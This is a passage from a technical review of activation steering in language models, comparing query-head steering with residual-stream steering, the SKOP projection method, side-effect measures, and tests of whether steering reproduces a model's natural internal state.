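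The same paper shows why selectivity needs a separate test. It studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The queries of one head in layer 10 carried information about both names and their order, so a vector added to such a head can change several things at once.

### Matching strength by side effect

The same coefficient can steer weakly in one place and strongly in another. In the DISCO experiments, the largest usable coefficient for queries was three to eight times the largest for values, so a comparison at the values' limit would have tested queries at between an eighth and a third of their own limit.

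A fairer comparison runs each condition at perhaps ten strengths and records both the share of answers with quotation marks and some measure of damage. Suppose that at one coefficient, r produces quotation marks in 60% of answers and lowers accuracy on arithmetic problems by 5 points, while the carried direction produces them in 10% of answers and leaves accuracy unchanged. If raising the carried direction's coefficient until it also lowers accuracy by 5 points brings its share to 55%, the relevant comparison is 60% against 55%. Sadeghi and Becker applied this principle by comparing directions that disturbed neutral text equally.

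*Locus* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) restricts steering to selected heads and to directions associated with chosen words. It puts its variants on a common scale by adding up the lengths of all the steering vectors, measured in the residual stream. Matching lengths this way does not work for query vectors, because the model never adds them to the stream.

Tallini and colleagues' results also show that measures of damage can disagree. When they suppressed flattery in deepseek-7b, the flattery score fell from 57.0 to 41.5 with ordinary mean-difference steering and to 14.9 with their method. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test was 51.3% with either method, against 51.4% without steering. But perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose from 10.7 to 11.4 with ordinary steering and to 20.4 with their method. They chose each method's strength on a separate validation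 set, which avoids tuning to the test but doesn't equalise the damage.

### Queries against the residual stream at one layer

The most direct comparison of residual and query steering comes from Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*. They steered only at layer 17 and measured how far the activations in later layers moved from their unsteered values. Residual steering moved them ten to a hundred times as far as query steering. They used a fixed steering strength, so the gap may partly reflect a weaker intervention in the queries.

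They then varied the steering strength and compared success with side effects. The model read a map drawn in text and had to write a short, safe or long path to a goal without crossing walls. They measured side effects by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities, which is zero when the two are identical. Query steering reached similar success rates with much less divergence. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the units of the coefficient.

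Their main method trains a sparse autoencoder for each query head and averages the feature activities over examples of each target behaviour. For a new prompt, it adjusts the feature activities step by step until they are closer to the target's average than to the others, then converts them back into queries. The edit therefore depends on the prompt, unlike a transferred direction, which is a fixed vector.

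The results for fixed vectors are less favourable to queries. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas compared several methods on TruthfulQA's open-ended questions, scoring each by the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The "optimised queries" in the table come from a version of their method without the autoencoder.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: score | Qwen3-4B: mean divergence | Llama 3.1 8B: score | Llama 3.1 8B: mean divergence |
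|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.5 | – | 73.7 | – |
| Fixed vector in the residual stream | 69.1 | 0.107 | 75.7 | 0.064 |
| Fixed vector in the queries | 70.8 | 0.031 | 78.7 | 0.082 |
| Optimised queries | 74.1 | 0.002 | 79.3 | 0.001 |

On Llama, the fixed query vector disturbed the output more than the residual vector did, but it also produced a larger gain (5.0 points against 2.1). Optimised edits in the same space caused only between a thirteenth and a sixtieth as much divergence as the fixed query vector. The method used to compute the edit therefore seems to matter more than whether the edit is applied to the queries.

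In a third task, the model wrote feedback for programming students at one of six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. With the fixed query vectors, the feedback matched the intended level in 16.5% of cases according to GPT-4o and 16.7% according to Claude. If the choice of target had no influence on the feedback, the average over the six targets would be one in six, or 16.7%. Residual steering did a little better, at 22.2% and 25.0%. A query vector with few side effects may have little effect of any kind, so divergence is informative only when considered together with the effect on the target behaviour.

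### What query steering costs

A grammar check can miss serious damage. Luo and colleagues steered the queries in all heads of LLaMA 3.1 8B, using the strength that worked best for each of four behaviours, and then tested the model on unrelated tasks. The task scores are averages over the four behaviours.

| Method | Corrigibility (1–4) | Instructions (IFBench) | Science (ARC) | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) |
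|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.94 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| Residual stream, all layers | 2.79 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| Queries | 3.22 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| Queries with SKOP | 3.19 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

Query steering cut arithmetic accuracy from 75.2% to 22.5%. Torop and colleagues had reached similar trait scores with at most 3% of answers incoherent, so a model can evidently stay fluent while losing most of its arithmetic ability.

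The steered answers suggest how this happens. When asked for the total cost of a $15 pizza plus a tip, the steered model said the price of the pizza was not provided. Luo and colleagues attribute such errors to attention moving from the few tokens that normally receive most of a head's attention to the many that normally receive little. For example, if a head gives 80% of its attention to the important tokens and steering lowers each of their attention scores by 1 relative to all the others, their share falls to about 60%.

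Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes the part of the query vector that causes this shift:

1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary tasks. At each step, find the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of a head's attention. These are the focus tokens, and the rest are tail tokens.
2. Take many pairs of a focus key k_a and a tail key k_b, and average the products of their differences: M = ⟨(k_a − k_b)(k_a − k_b)ᵀ⟩.
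3. Find the perpendicular directions that contribute most to M, and keep the fewest that account for 90% of the total.
4. Remove these directions from the head's query vector u and steer with what remains.

When αu is added to a query, the average squared change in the score gap between a focus token and a tail token is α² uᵀMu / d_head. Removing the leading directions of M from u therefore eliminates most of this change, but the remaining vector can still move attention from one focus token to another. The broader projection described earlier removed the main directions in which all keys vary, and the steering effect disappeared.

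SKOP applies the projection only in the 20% of heads most at risk. It ranks heads by uᵀMu / ‖u‖², which measures how much a unit vector along u would disturb the gap. The other heads receive the original vectors. Most heads have a risk close to zero, so projecting the vectors in every head would weaken the steering for little benefit.

Arithmetic accuracy recovered to 66.6%, and corrigibility barely fell. These arithmetic scores come from only 100 questions, and how much accuracy drops depends heavily on steering strength. In a separate test of power-seeking at strength 5, accuracy was 75% without steering, 53% with ordinary query steering and 70% with SKOP. The margin of error on a score near 70% is about 9 points, so 70% and 75% are not reliably different. The share of answers that wrongly claimed missing information fell from 11% to 1%, while the power-seeking score hardly changed, from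 2.50 to 2.43.

Projection also shortens the vector, which could reduce damage by itself. To test this, Luo and colleagues shortened the original vectors in the same heads by the same amount. Steering scores on TruthfulQA were almost equal, at 64.5 for the shortened vectors and 64.1 for SKOP, but average accuracy across common sense and arithmetic was 36.4% with the shortened vectors and 62.6% with SKOP. SKOP therefore does less damage because of the direction it removes, not because it shortens the vector. The same control could test any claim that a transferred direction does less damage than a residual-stream one.

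The results for Gemma 2 9B are less consistent. In the main comparison, ordinary query steering has a power-seeking score of 1.93 and SKOP has 2.25, but ordinary steering scores 2.61 in a separate test of SKOP's settings. Measured from the unsteered score of 1.62, SKOP kept all of ordinary steering's effect by the first figure but only 64% by the second.

Side effects also depend on prompt length. For their quotation-mark test, Luo and colleagues hid a piece of information in texts of increasing length and asked LLaMA 3.1 8B to retrieve it.

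| Length (tokens) | Retrieved: no steering | Retrieved: queries | Retrieved: SKOP | Quoted: queries | Quoted: SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 88.5% | 84.6% |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 89.1% | 95.0% | 65.5% | 79.8% |
| 16,000 | 97.8% | 72.6% | 88.2% | 36.4% | 71.6% |

With 1,000-token prompts, query steering looks harmless and slightly stronger than SKOP. With 16,000-token prompts, retrieval accuracy falls by a quarter and the steering loses more than half of its effect on formatting. A transfer test that uses only short prompts would miss both losses.

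### How the test can mislead

Choosing heads on the test data is the easiest way to get a false positive. If none of the 1,024 query heads in LLaMA 3.1 8B carried any information about a concept, each would classify 100 balanced test examples with an accuracy of about 50%, give or take 5 points. The best of 1,024 independent heads would still reach about 66% by luck, then fall back to 50% on new examples. Heads therefore have to be chosen using the validation set. The same applies to picking the best of several layers or strengths.

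False negatives are likely when the effect is spread over many heads. Luo and colleagues measured this on TruthfulQA at a fixed strength of 4:

| Heads steered | Steering score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | – |
| The 20% at highest risk | 54.5 | 8.4 |
| The other 80% | 58.2 | 12.1 |
| All | 65.6 | 19.5 |

The two separate gains add up to about the gain from steering all heads, so both groups contribute. If the 19.5 points were shared equally among 1,024 heads, each would contribute about 0.02 points, far too little to detect. A transferred direction could therefore show no effect when tested in one head at a time, even though it works across the full set. It is better to start with all heads and then remove groups of them.

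### The dormant-pathway objection

Subspace patching replaces an activation's component along some direction with the component from another prompt. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that this can change the output as though a concept had changed, even if the model doesn't store the concept along that direction, because the patch may activate a dormant pathway that the model doesn't use to represent the concept.

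A feature can be perfectly decodable from a head's queries without affecting its attention. In an invented example, a head's query is (1, 0) if the prompt asks for quotation marks and (−1, 0) if it doesn't, and its keys are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The query reveals whether the prompt asks for quotation marks, but every attention score is 0 in both cases.

Suppose we patch the query (−1, 0) with the component of (1, 0) along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The two queries differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the patched query is (0, 1). The scores, before dividing by √d_head, become 1 and −1, and attention moves sharply toward the first token. Patching either coordinate alone would not change the scores. The diagonal patch changes them because it converts a difference in a coordinate that attention ignores partly into a change in a coordinate that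 attention uses but that normally never varies.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attribute the illusions that Makelov, Lange and Nanda found in real models to the way those experiments trained and evaluated the directions. The reply weakens the claim that such illusions are common, but it doesn't undermine the example above. Both groups agree that a successful patch is not enough evidence by itself to establish a discovery about the model.

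Some transferred directions are more prone to this problem than others. In the example, the mean difference of the queries is (2, 0), which has no component along the dormant coordinate, so steering with it would correctly fail. Training a vector for its effect on the output could easily produce the diagonal. A direction carried over from a distant layer could also lie along the diagonal, since it may not match how the head's queries differ. To check for this, one can isolate the part of the query vector that can change attention, which is the part along which the head's keys vary. If the queries don't naturally differ along it when the concept changes, steering is using a route that the model doesn't otherwise use.

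### Matching behaviour and matching internal state

Even if the transferred direction passes every control and the model puts its answers in quotation marks, the model might not be in the state that a real instruction would produce. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this distinction in the residual stream in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*

The researchers began with a task in which the internal state has known consequences. They trained language models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a single bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal representation of this bit at one token without changing the visible text. If later computation uses the edited value, the next state should be the result of applying the next move to that value.

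In a Qwen model, this happened in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random subspaces. When the researchers changed the next move, the prediction changed to match, which would not happen if the edit merely favoured a particular answer.

They then steered the same model with a function vector, an average of the outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. It produced the target state in 64% of new cases, not far below the direct edit. Only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace that the direct edit used, though this is well above the 0.4% expected for a random vector.

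The contrast was sharper on two ordinary tasks, in which Qwen changed verbs from present to past tense and Llama translated English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten examples with the answers shuffled, which hides the task. The researchers tried to restore the correct behaviour by editing the last token's activation at one layer. A score of 100% means the edit produced the same average gain as replacing that token's activation at this layer and every later one with its value from the correctly ordered prompt.

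| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Other directions as long as the function vector | 18% to 67% | −32% to 9% |

The natural change is the difference between the model's activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. The vectors that steered the model effectively were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At the natural scale, both these vectors and the model's own activation from the correct prompt had almost no effect. Steering therefore didn't work by recreating the state that the model normally reaches at that layer. Three other directions built from task data worked better than the function vector in Qwen, so the effect there was not specific to the intended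 task.

The one-layer replacement may have failed because the edits came early, at layers 7 and 8. The last token may not yet have held information about the task from the examples, and later heads would still attend to the shuffled examples. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant state could lie at other tokens or form in later layers. They also tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well at that layer.

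The same comparison can be made in head space by recording the queries on prompts with and without the quotation-mark instruction, then comparing the length of the steering vector with the natural difference between them. In the fixed-strength tests by Luo and colleagues, the query vectors were four or five times the mean difference before projection, which is much closer to the natural scale than 26 or 77 times. If the natural queries have no effect and the vector works only at several times their difference, the vector may be a useful control without being the signal that the heads normally use.

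A stricter behavioural check can change what the correct response would be. Some test questions should require answers that contain quoted speech, and others should require long answers in several paragraphs. A model that follows the instruction closes the quotation at the very end and usually switches to single marks for the speech inside. If steering has only made the quotation mark a more likely token, the marks will tend to appear in the wrong places.
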